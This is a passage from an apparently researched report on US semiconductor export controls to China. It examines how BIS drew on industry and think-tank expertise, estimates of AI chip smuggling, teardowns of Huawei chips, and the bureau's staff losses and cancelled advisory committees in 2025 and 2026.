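| Drop the special restrictions on Americans who support Chinese chipmaking | Refused, but BIS clarified and narrowed them |
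| Rely more on companies' own compliance programmes | Refused |

BIS mostly accepted requests to clarify the rule but not requests to weaken it. It decided the central question against the industry. Three months after SIA had asked for a pause, BIS brought the A800 under control, as well as less powerful chips, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. The industry's clearest substantive gains were the exemption for many gaming chips and the notice procedure for others.

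The toolmakers had been asking for restraint for longer. In November 2020 their trade association, SEMI, argued in comments on a different rule that most chipmaking equipment was not essential to national security and was widely available abroad. It asked BIS to favor controls on particular users and uses, and not to act before allied governments did. In 2022 BIS acted alone and controlled a list of machines by type, though it also controlled end uses. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted some similar restrictions, but Thornton complained in 2023 that neither country restricted what its citizens could do for Chinese factories, so their toolmakers could keep selling most equipment there.

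Thornton also said that Chinese toolmakers had won nearly half the machinery tenders from Chinese chip factories in the first half of 2023. This is useful evidence if accurate, and BIS could check it against published tenders. But like SEMI's evidence on etching machines in 2014, it came from an interested party. A count of tenders also does not show how advanced the machines were.

### The case for consulting earlier

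Companies have a serious complaint about BIS issuing both rules as interim final rules, which take effect before officials have considered the public's comments. Thornton said the rules came out on "irregular and compressed" timetables and asked BIS to publish a proposal first in future. One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that the government did not fully understand many aspects of commercial supply chains and technology.

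The text of the 2022 rule partly supports this complaint. It measured chips in "operations" without defining the word, and BIS later agreed this was ambiguous. It also mistakenly applied national-security controls to some know-how about computers, so companies needed permission to share it with almost every country. One person, either a GAO interviewee or a commenter, said two engineers could read the same part of the rules in completely different ways.

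Even the 2023 revision contained confusing passages. BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the data-rate measure in the revised chip entry, but the limits in the same document contain no such measure, and both National Law Review and Baker McKenzie reported that BIS had removed it. Another commenter asked BIS to confirm that stand-alone data storage equipment was not a "component" under the supercomputer controls. BIS replied that it disagreed, then that such equipment was not a component of a computer, and then that it counted as a component for the purposes of the rule. An industry reviewer with a day to read the draft would surely have noticed these problems.

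BIS answered that it had consulted its committees in 2022 but had to act fast. It said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking machines and parts for supercomputers. It also denied abandoning a habit of consulting first, saying that before the 2010s it had issued most of its rules without publishing a proposal beforehand. The stockpiling argument is strong for machines that a factory can use for ten years, but it is weaker as a defense of a drafting mistake that a few reviewers could have corrected in confidence.

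Consultation works best on mistakes that nobody gains from. Every exporter wants to know what counts as an operation, so companies can be trusted to point out that the word is undefined. But a company could profit from the gap in the data-rate condition. If BIS had published the limit as a proposal in July 2022, Nvidia could have had the A800 ready on the day the rule took effect, but independent engineers would also have had months to point out the problem. Instead, the private order in August gave Nvidia early notice of the test, before BIS was asking anyone outside the agency for comments.

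SIA wanted BIS to consult more widely than its technical committees. It suggested the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Export Administration, a group of outside advisers that the government had just relaunched, and wanted chip companies to have seats on it. The request had not succeeded by April 2025, three months after BIS issued its "diffusion rule" on AI-chip sales to most of the world. That month, SIA was asking the Commerce Department to revive the subcommittee and update the technical committees' membership, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025).

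### What a redesign can prove

A company that reads a published limit and builds a product below it is obeying the law, so the A800 does not show that chipmakers gave BIS bad advice. BIS told GAO that some companies had redesigned their chips to perform slightly below the limits. Thornton argued that companies should not have to "interpret the spirit of the law". That argument is convenient for the companies, but it is also consistent with how numerical limits work, because a limit, unlike a ban, allows sales of weaker products.

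The data-rate condition has at least three innocent explanations. Officials may have known about the gap and thought that a slower connection would hurt Chinese developers enough, as Lam's comment suggests it might. They may have accepted some leakage in order to spare gaming chips. Or they may have overlooked the problem because they were rushed. A less innocent possibility is that someone from a chip company recommended the condition, knowing how easily the company could get round it. The timing of the A800 is consistent with this, but the August order explains the timing just as well. And if Nvidia had been choosing the limits, it would presumably have set them above the A100.

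Records showing that companies told officials one thing while their own engineers were planning another would be stronger evidence of biased advice. An example would be a memo from spring 2022 in which a chipmaker assured BIS that no useful chip could run below 600 gigabytes a second when it was already testing one. No such memo is public, and neither are the minutes of the closed ISTAC sessions, which might clear the companies.

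The information advantage also cannot explain why BIS took so long to fix the rules. The A800's data rate was public from November 2022, and its computing performance was hardly a secret. BIS still took eleven months to publish new limits, which took effect on 17 November 2023. It spent some of that time on the comments, on talks with allies and on working out the density measure with ISTAC. But BIS could have sent Nvidia another private letter about the A800 within weeks, as the government had done for the A100, without any more facts from the company.

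## Independent analysts as a source of expertise, 2019 to 2026

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). CSET hired researchers to study AI and national security, some of whom worked on chip exports. Researchers at other institutes did similar work, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). BIS could now consult detailed research on chips by people who did not sell them.

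These policy researchers work mostly from documents, such as customs data, company filings and Chinese purchasing records. In 2022, for example, CSET researchers found that the Chinese armed forces and state-owned arms makers were obtaining American chips despite the controls, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

Some companies study chips for paying customers. TechInsights buys phones and processors, opens them, and measures and photographs the chips inside. It can often identify the manufacturing process used to make a chip, even if the seller wants to keep it secret. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter, uses the capacity of a company's factories, the share of chips that work, and the supply of parts such as memory to estimate how many chips the company will produce.

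None of these analysts can normally see licence applications, classified reports or the designs of unreleased chips.

### From a think-tank paper to the White House

The clearest case of a researcher moving from a paper to a government post comes from CSET's work on chipmaking machines. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) looked for "chokepoints", things that Chinese chip factories needed and only the United States and its allies could supply. The most important were two kinds of machine that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns, while argon fluoride immersion machines, an older type, print through a thin layer of water. Khan recommended that the United States and its allies normally refuse licences to export either kind to China. China would then have to keep importing its most advanced chips, and governments could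 withhold those chips from particular users, such as China's armed forces.

Two months later NSCAI, a commission Congress had set up to study AI and national security, made almost the same recommendation. *Technology Protection*, a chapter of its report, urged the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to move towards refusing licences for the same two kinds of machine. The commission also concluded that the Commerce Department lacked the technical capacity to design such policies well. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, as a commissioner, so a link to Khan's paper is likely, although the commission's summary of the chapter does not mention it.

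Khan joined the National Security Council staff that April and later advised the Commerce Secretary on critical and emerging technologies, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile by IFP, the think tank he joined afterwards. Tarun Chhabra, the council's senior director for technology, had also been a CSET fellow, according to ITIF's *Tarun Chhabra*. So two former CSET researchers were working on technology at the council in January 2022, when it sent BIS information that BIS used for its first chip rule. GAO, which reported the council's contribution, did not describe the information or name the people who compiled it.

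The October 2022 rule followed Khan's paper only in part. It restricted advanced chipmaking machines, as Khan had proposed. But Khan had also advised the government to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses" and to avoid acting alone where foreign suppliers existed. The government instead acted alone and restricted exports of the best AI chips to all customers in China. Khan may have changed position by then, or other officials may have made the decision.

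Critics have described CSET's role in much stronger terms. The controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Jacobin's evidence is that senior White House officials had, while at CSET, written about using export controls to slow China's progress in AI.

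That is true of Khan, but "carefully directed" is a much stronger claim. CSET wrote in its own account of 2022 that it had contributed actively to discussions of export controls. Its contributions included a historical study, published that July, of how unilateral controls on satellites had hurt American companies. An institute steering the government towards unilateral controls on chips would be unlikely to publish such a study. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) named Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as an architect of the policy. The record supports a narrower claim, that people who had argued for controls at CSET later held posts in which they could promote those controls.

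### Other ways into the government

Analysts can also send comments to BIS, as anyone can. CNAS (2024) published a comment on the October 2023 chip rule that cited earlier papers on smuggling by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. Comments are the easiest route to trace because BIS usually answers them when it revises a rule, though it does not always name the commenter.

Other analysts testify to Congress. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee that smugglers fool inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers they have already sent to China and sticking them on other servers. Allen took this from an investigation by The Information, a news site.

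BIS officials sometimes visit the institutes. CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) records the head of BIS discussing the 2022 rule at CNAS twenty days after its release. Because the rule was already out, the event is evidence that BIS and CNAS were in contact, not that CNAS advised BIS on the rule.

Seats on the advisory committees seem to be rarer for independent analysts. None of the first ten people on BIS's March 2026 list for its emerging-technology committee worked for a think tank.

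Fellowships and temporary posts bring in more people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed fellows in government offices and think tanks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group. A federal law also lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Ben Buchanan, who had directed a CSET project, after he joined the Biden administration, and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

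People also move from government to think tanks. Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, and later testified to a House subcommittee as a think-tank fellow (McGuire, 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official who asked Congress to double the bureau's budget, became a CSET fellow while practising as an export-control lawyer. Former officials know how a rule works in practice and may remember classified evidence that they cannot cite. But they are often judging policies they helped to make, and readers cannot check what they remember.

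### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Grunewald, of IAPS, and Fist, who had posts at CNAS and the Institute for Progress, tried to estimate how many banned AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Nobody had counted them, but selling the chips is legal inside China, so many sellers advertise, and reporters had interviewed some of them.

The two researchers searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for servers and 75 for single processors. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for the server sellers and 400 for the others. If every advertiser had that much, the total would be:

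(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist acknowledged that most big deals probably never appear on these websites and that some of the advertisements may be fakes. They therefore treated the advertisements mainly as proof that a market existed, and built a separate model to estimate its size.

The main part of the model multiplies the number of sellers by their average sales. Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value at random from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to see how widely the answers vary. A rough calculation with middle values gives much the same result. Seventy-five sellers is about twice the low figure and half the high one, and 130 chips a month is similarly placed in the other range:

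75 sellers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips

The model also assigned a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using a second method alongside the first, in which cloud-computing companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips and send some on to China. It included about a 5 percent chance that the whole approach was wrong. The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, and the published range was 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On these figures, smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year.

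The weakest input is sales per seller. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range Grunewald and Fist used. At that rate, 75 sellers would account for only 15,000 chips. The other hundred thousand or so depend on the assumption that many sellers sold far more than this. Reports of single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips give that assumption some support, but reporters are also more likely to hear about big orders. The paper's wording is sometimes firmer than its model supports. It says the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, but in the model that is only more likely than not.

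The two had earlier found a smaller problem. Their best guess in CNAS (2023) was that hundreds of chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China illegally in 2023.

Two later estimates, one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk and one by the research group Epoch AI, were fairly close. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares all three. Each range in brackets has a 90 percent probability of containing the true number under its model.

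| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024. One half of Epoch AI's model covers sales inside China, and for 2024 it uses the same range as CNAS for the number of sellers and much the same range for sales per seller. If Grunewald and Fist were wrong about sales per seller, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

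The other half of Epoch AI's model is a better check because it starts from criminal cases and press investigations of chips that disappeared on the way to their official buyers. Together, these chips have the computing speed of about 280,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had found at its sites. The courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

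Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling investigators and reporters detect. Before any discount for false allegations, 280,000 known chips imply a total of 350,000 if they catch 80 percent and 2.8 million if they catch 10 percent. Epoch AI settled on about 25 percent, partly because studies of tax evasion had found a similar rate. This half of the model gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 700,000 for the half that uses the CNAS ranges.

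These results show that smuggling is more than a minor problem, and an official could reasonably use them to argue for more investigators. But the ranges are much too wide to show whether enforcement is improving, since even a large fall in smuggling from one year to the next could go undetected.

### Taking Huawei's chips apart

TechInsights gets its evidence by taking devices apart. In 2023 it took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone for Bloomberg, the teardown that prompted Jake Sullivan to ask for details. It published its first notice within about a day. TechInsights measured the processor at 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than its predecessor, and identified features of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's N+2 manufacturing process. *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* reports that N+2 was SMIC's second version of a 7-nanometre process and that the chip was the most advanced TechInsights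 had seen a Chinese factory make without extreme ultraviolet machines.

Anyone with the right microscopes could buy the phone and check. A second firm did so and also identified SMIC's N+2 process, according to Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*.

People still disagreed about what the finding meant. *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* (Manners, 2024) reports that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said it showed the controls were working, because the chip was years behind American ones. Critics could reply that the controls were supposed to keep SMIC from getting that far. To settle the argument, officials would need to know how many of SMIC's chips worked and what each one cost, which a teardown cannot measure directly.

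TechInsights had a more direct effect the following year, when it took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC, the big Taiwanese manufacturer. Because Huawei was under American restrictions, this pointed to a possible violation. Unnamed sources told The Japan Times (2024) that TechInsights informed TSMC before publishing and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. BIS officials met TSMC executives in mid-October to ask, among other things, whether distributors were giving China access to restricted technology, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Huawei said it had "never launched the 910B chip".

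The best confirmation of TechInsights' finding came from TSMC. Notebookcheck reported that when another teardown found a TSMC chip in the newer Ascend 910C, TSMC said it was the same one "analyzed by this organization in October 2024". TSMC had an obvious interest in saying the chip was not a newer one, but it had no reason to admit making the chip analyzed in 2024 if TechInsights had been wrong.

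The discovery that TSMC had made the chip changed what officials needed to do. If SMIC had made it, BIS would mainly have had to worry about the machines SMIC could buy. Instead, BIS urgently needed to find out how Huawei had placed an order with a company that was supposed to refuse its business. This is the best-documented case of outside analysis reaching BIS, which received it through TSMC.

### Forecasting Huawei's output

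In a second study in 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei would produce that year. It worked from the supply of memory, because each processor needs fast memory beside it and Chinese factories could not make enough of the best kind, called high-bandwidth memory. The estimate has four parts:

| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
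| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Huawei's processors are much weaker than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI converted both companies' output into H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million units came to 880,000, a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

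Epoch AI noted that its total closely matched a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. But half the total, the 750,000 units of the 950PR, came from another press report of Huawei's plans, so both figures may come from Huawei. The forecast for later years depends on SemiAnalysis. It expects China's largest memory maker to raise production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers (silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once) a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

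The main conclusion would hold even if the estimate were well off. If Huawei makes twice as many processors as Epoch AI expects, its share is still below 8 percent of Nvidia's. An official deciding whether Huawei could soon replace Nvidia in China can therefore use an estimate like this despite its doubtful inputs. The more specific finding that memory is limiting Huawei would be useful for choosing the next control, but it depends more on SemiAnalysis, which had already reached the same conclusion in 2025.

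### Shared sources and copied errors

Analysts often depend on the companies they write about. Bloomberg's figure for Megaspeed's missing chips relies on Nvidia's count of what it found at the sites. Grunewald and Fist used The Information's account of a $120 million order for 2,400 chips. Its reporter had interviewed Nvidia employees and distributors as well as eight smugglers. Analysts, like BIS, usually have to ask a chipmaker what it plans to sell next year.

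Outsiders also lack the details investigators need to bring a case, which Grunewald and Fist listed as the exporter's identity, the names of the people involved, and the chips' serial numbers. Open sources had exposed chip smuggling to Russia in more detail, but only because Ukrainian soldiers had collected Russian weapons containing the chips. Nobody can do the same in China, where people who gather such information risk arrest.

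When several analysts use the same few numbers, a mistake in one report can easily turn up in others. Grunewald and Fist used figures from CSIS and Reuters that put the number of chips TSMC had made for Huawei at between 2 and 3 million. An Ascend 910C contains two of these chips, and about three-quarters of the processors survive assembly, so they calculated that Huawei could build between 750,000 and 1,125,000 processors. In *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Tom's Hardware accepted that Huawei had been stockpiling but found several technical errors in the CSIS report. SemiAnalysis put the number of TSMC chips at 2.9 million, according to The Decoder. The estimates are similar, but a reader who sees the result in a third paper will not learn how uncertain they were.

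A change in wording can mislead readers just as much. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over the Huawei chips. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion.

Probably few analysts at the policy institutes have designed a chip. Fist had worked on AI chips and software for five years, and Grunewald had been a software engineer. That experience is useful for studying smuggling, but less useful for judging how cheaply a company could redesign a processor to stay under a limit.

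Two CSIS reports differ on how far American export controls have driven China to replace American chipmaking machines. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says the controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do so. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China was already committed to replacing the machines, and cites $1.3 billion in state support for the toolmaker Naura in 2021. Both could be right, since a government can speed up a policy it already had. The reports' summaries don't show how much of the effort was due to the controls, so BIS would need staff who could work that out.

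### Who pays the analysts

CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly its whole budget, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, also paid for the CNAS paper on smuggling and has supported AI research at RAND. In May 2025 another institute announced a project on AI chip controls with the foundation's support (IST, 2025). Epoch AI, which checked the CNAS estimate, has also received grants from it. A BIS official who reads several reports on chip smuggling may therefore be reading work partly funded by the same foundation.

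Nvidia loses sales when BIS tightens a limit, while a foundation that worries about AI gains no revenue from it. But the foundation has a view and can choose whom to support. If it paid for ten studies of how to enforce chip controls and none of what the controls cost American companies, officials would hear much more about enforcement than about cost, even if every author was honest and every figure correct.

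CNAS answers that it keeps "strict intellectual independence and sole editorial direction and control" over its work. It says it doesn't lobby or take positions as an institution, and it publishes the names of its donors every year. These safeguards help protect against donors who want to change a conclusion. They don't affect which subjects donors choose to fund, but disclosure does let readers notice when several reports have the same funder.

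AI developers have a more direct stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports export controls on chips. Tarun Chhabra, who joined the company after leaving the White House, explained why in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that hardware was America's advantage for the next several years and that American chips should not help Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic competes with those developers and needs many chips itself, so it could benefit commercially if fewer went to China. Its argument may still be right, but officials should discount it much as they discount Nvidia's argument for looser rules. The philanthropic money has some connection to this interest too, because Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

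The large Washington institutes also accept donations from companies, including defence contractors. An arms maker has little to gain from a particular limit on AI chips, though it may benefit from a general sense of rivalry with China. A donation from a chipmaker or toolmaker would be a more serious conflict for a report on what BIS should control. Readers would want it disclosed on the report's first page rather than in an annual list of donors.

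Companies that sell research have to please their customers. TechInsights gave its first analyses of the Ascend 910C to paying subscribers and told everyone else to contact its sales team (TechInsights 2025). A surprising finding is good advertising for such a firm, which is a reason to wait for a second teardown. However, a false finding would drive away customers who know how to check.

Some SemiAnalysis readers trade shares, and a forecast that Huawei will run short of memory can affect the share prices of several companies. These readers want accurate forecasts, which gives SemiAnalysis a better incentive than most. But they also pay to know things before other people do, so SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to keep some of its data and methods private. Grunewald and Fist put the code for their smuggling model online, where anyone can change the number of sellers and see how the total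 changes. BIS can subscribe to SemiAnalysis, but it may not be able to test the newsletter's figures in the same way.

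## Staff losses and fewer committees, 2025 and 2026

BIS can safely use outside research only if someone on its staff can check it, and starting in early 2025 it lost many of the people who could. In the same period, it told its remaining staff to talk less to companies, and most of its advisory committees stopped meeting.

### Counting the departures

Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (10 April 2026), reprinted by Transport Topics, gives the fullest account of the losses. The reporters started from the 218 Export Administration employees in a March 2024 budget request. They looked for changes on LinkedIn profiles and BIS's website, interviewed people who knew about the moves, and found that nearly a fifth of the employees, or about 40 people, had left.

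The reporters may have missed some departures, because not everyone has an up-to-date LinkedIn profile. The 218 included some vacant positions, so the share of employees who left could be slightly higher. But the count doesn't include new hires, and BIS may have replaced some of the people who left.

Firmer figures for the whole bureau come from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records. BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 percent, which implies a drop from about 530 to about 430. Not all of these employees worked on exports. About half of the roughly 85 people in the office that restricts foreign information technology had also left.

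Neither figure shows how many engineers BIS lost. People familiar with the departures told the reporters that several engineers and senior advisers had left, along with at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Even a few engineers could account for a large share of BIS's chip expertise, since its 2024 correction to the chip rules named only one official for technical questions about electronics.

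BIS also lost experience at the top. Ten of the twelve most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. At least 13 senior officials had left, nine of whom had worked at BIS for ten years or more. An official who dealt with Nvidia's A800 in 2022 would know to ask what a company could sell just below a proposed limit, a question that a new engineer who was just as good at the mathematics might not think of.

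The Commerce Department declined to comment. An unnamed person familiar with BIS's operations said many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked. White House spokesman Kush Desai said the bureau was taking a "nimble and hands-on approach" and would no longer rubber-stamp important decisions. In its review, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also complained that licensing was too lenient. If the departed officers did approve sales too easily, their departure may have made BIS stricter, but it will not have improved the bureau's ability to judge hardware.

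The same person said that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. That would nearly replace the number of staff lost, but most of the new hires would do other jobs. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, mostly to fund hundreds of enforcement posts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the increase at $44 million and reports that BIS began by hiring mainly agents and overseas officers. Agents can trace servers after export, but BIS needs engineers to decide which servers to control.

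### Licences processed and days waited

The licensing figures cover different periods and goods. Two of those in the table come from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), where she is the senior Democrat. The others come from Bloomberg's story.

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | Fiscal 2025 | 30,500, or 20% below the 2019–2023 average |
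| Applications processed | 2025 | Down about 25% in a year |
| Average wait, all goods | 2025 | 62 days, up from 38 in 2023 |
| Average wait, chips going to allies such as Japan | First half of 2025 | 76 days |

SIA, the chipmakers' association, calculated the 76 days from its members' records. The person familiar with BIS's operations answered that chips need a licence for allied countries only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, SIA's cases were unusually difficult, and comparing them with an average for all goods exaggerates the slowdown. The rise from 38 to 62 days is a fairer measure.

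For the 25 percent fall, the same person blamed partly a 43-day government shutdown and partly a 15 percent drop in applications. A rough calculation shows how much these could explain. If BIS processed nothing for 43 days and otherwise kept up with the smaller number of applications, its output would have been this share of the previous year's:

0.85 × (322 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.75

The two causes could therefore account for the whole fall. The calculation favors BIS, though, because companies probably filed fewer applications during the shutdown, in which case it counts some of the effect twice. The shutdown also can't explain the fiscal 2025 figure, because it began on 1 October, the day after that fiscal year ended. Fewer applications should also have made waits shorter.

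Orders from senior officials are a more likely cause of the longer waits. Soon after the new administration took office, BIS told licensing officers to suspend all processing, according to a person familiar with the matter and photographs of an officer's written procedures. The pause lasted months. Several people also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded to make the final decision. The person familiar with BIS's operations said that the account of Lutnick's role was false and that closer control had not caused a backlog.

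If the critics are right, an application could wait weeks for a senior official after the engineers had finished with it, so the delays are poor evidence of how much expertise BIS had lost. The drop in additions to the Entity List of restricted foreign buyers is also poor evidence. By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 465 names in 2023, 143 in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. The additions stopped in October 2025, the month the United States and China agreed on a trade truce, which suggests a political decision more than a shortage of analysts.

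In one reported case, superiors ignored their staff's expertise. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Transport Topics reported that career staff had warned Kessler that this would be hard to carry out, although the person familiar with the bureau disputed the account. BIS suspended the rule within two months, but it did so as part of the truce with China, so the suspension does not prove the staff right.

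### Shorter meetings, then none

In March 2025 Kessler told BIS employees at an internal meeting to limit their conversations with companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns*. BIS's calendar shows that by the end of March the agency had cancelled three committee meetings and postponed two, including a February meeting of ISTAC, the committee for chips and computers. All six committees then met in the spring and summer.

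The change seems to have followed a meeting of the committee on regulations in June. During the public session, a BIS employee mentioned that the bureau was working on the rule about subsidiaries of listed firms. Companies therefore knew of the rule nearly four months before BIS published it, and anyone who wanted to change the ownership of a Chinese subsidiary before then had time to do so.

By September, the public parts of the last five committee meetings had lasted less than a minute each. The regulations committee's session on 9 September took 36 seconds. BIS muted every caller's line, so nobody outside the committee could speak. It also told some members that it planned to limit most public sessions to 15 minutes, hold them only online, and require senior approval before officials gave updates.

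BIS had a legitimate reason to stop its staff from revealing unfinished rules, but it could have done that without muting the audience. One former official recalled that two freight forwarders, companies that arrange shipments for exporters, once dialled in with helpful recommendations on trade rules and raised questions that the appointed members might not have thought of. Several former officials also doubted that the muting complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, since BIS's own meeting notices told the public that they could make oral statements.

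Felice Laird, a trade consultant who had spoken at the June meeting, was less sure that the sessions were worth much. Senior officials rarely attended, and Laird had urged BIS to replace or revoke its rule on worldwide AI-chip sales but got no answer. Laird would have welcomed closed sessions if decision-makers attended, but did not expect them to.

At first, then, the cuts fell on outsiders. ISTAC's August meeting was scheduled for two days with almost no public session, so company members presumably had nearly all of that time in private with officials. Members lost their access in the autumn. The 2025 calendar on BIS's website marks all seven meetings from 16 October as cancelled. Six fell during the government shutdown, which is enough to explain their cancellation, but the seventh was scheduled for 9 December, almost four weeks after the government reopened.

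The chip industry lost another channel in the same period, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Export Administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had re-established it in January 2024 and asked for nominations. President Trump left it out of an order continuing certain advisory committees, and it ended on 30 September 2025, according to the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*.

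### No public notice on ISTAC

By 10 June 2026, the committees page on BIS's website listed only two groups: ETTAC, the committee on emerging technologies, and a new Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee. ISTAC and the four other older committees were no longer listed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have published any notice or charter ending ISTAC or the other committees. ISTAC's latest charter, filed on 3 June 2025, runs for two years unless the government ends it sooner. In September 2026 the Commerce Department's page still listed ISTAC and the others as current, though it marked the export subcommittee as terminated. The department ended 14 other advisory groups in February 2025 but did not publish its *Notice of Termination of 14 Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) until more than three months later, so a notice for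 ISTAC could still follow.

Under ISTAC's charter, a BIS employee must call or approve every meeting, and members serve for as long as the Secretary of Commerce wants them. The department could therefore leave the committee in existence with no meetings and no members, so BIS may not have needed to abolish it. Chipmakers might be able to make the department act by using their old right to request a committee, which was still in force when BIS renewed the charter.

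Saving money is an unlikely motive, since ISTAC's estimated yearly cost is about 0.1 percent of the $44 million Congress added to BIS's budget.

The new deregulation committee is meant to advise on simpler procedures and better compliance, so it is closer to the old regulations committee than to ISTAC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* page shows only "Coming soon" where it should describe the group and list its members. Trade lawyers and compliance managers would be natural members, and they could explain which forms waste time, but probably not how easily an engineer could get a chip under a limit.

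### New terms for the emerging-technology committee

ETTAC was therefore the only committee with a technical subject left on BIS's list. BIS filed a new charter for it on 6 August 2026 that differs in several ways from the June 2024 charter.

| | 2024 charter | 2026 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | 40, plus government employees | 50, apparently including government employees |
| Security clearance | Secret, or higher if necessary | Top Secret with access to restricted intelligence, or the Energy Department's Q clearance |
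| Background | Leading engineers and scientists active in their fields | Expertise in emerging technologies or other relevant fields, such as export controls or national security policy |
| Foreign agents and firms under foreign-government control | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Estimated yearly cost | $43,367 | $27,498 |

The higher clearance could improve the advice, because members can see intelligence about what a foreign army is trying to build. But it also narrows the pool of candidates. Engineers at defence contractors and scientists at nuclear weapons laboratories may already have the right clearance, but a professor who designs chips probably does not, and the checks can take many months. Until the checks are finished, new members may attend only the committee work that their existing clearance covers. Engineers who are not American citizens cannot join, and many people who design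 chips in the United States are immigrants.

Chip company employees can still serve on ETTAC. Because outside members are still representatives, an Nvidia employee with the right clearance could help the committee recommend controls on a technology that Nvidia sells. The 2026 charter does not require outside members to withdraw from discussions or disclose their investments. It does require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which also covers unclassified information.

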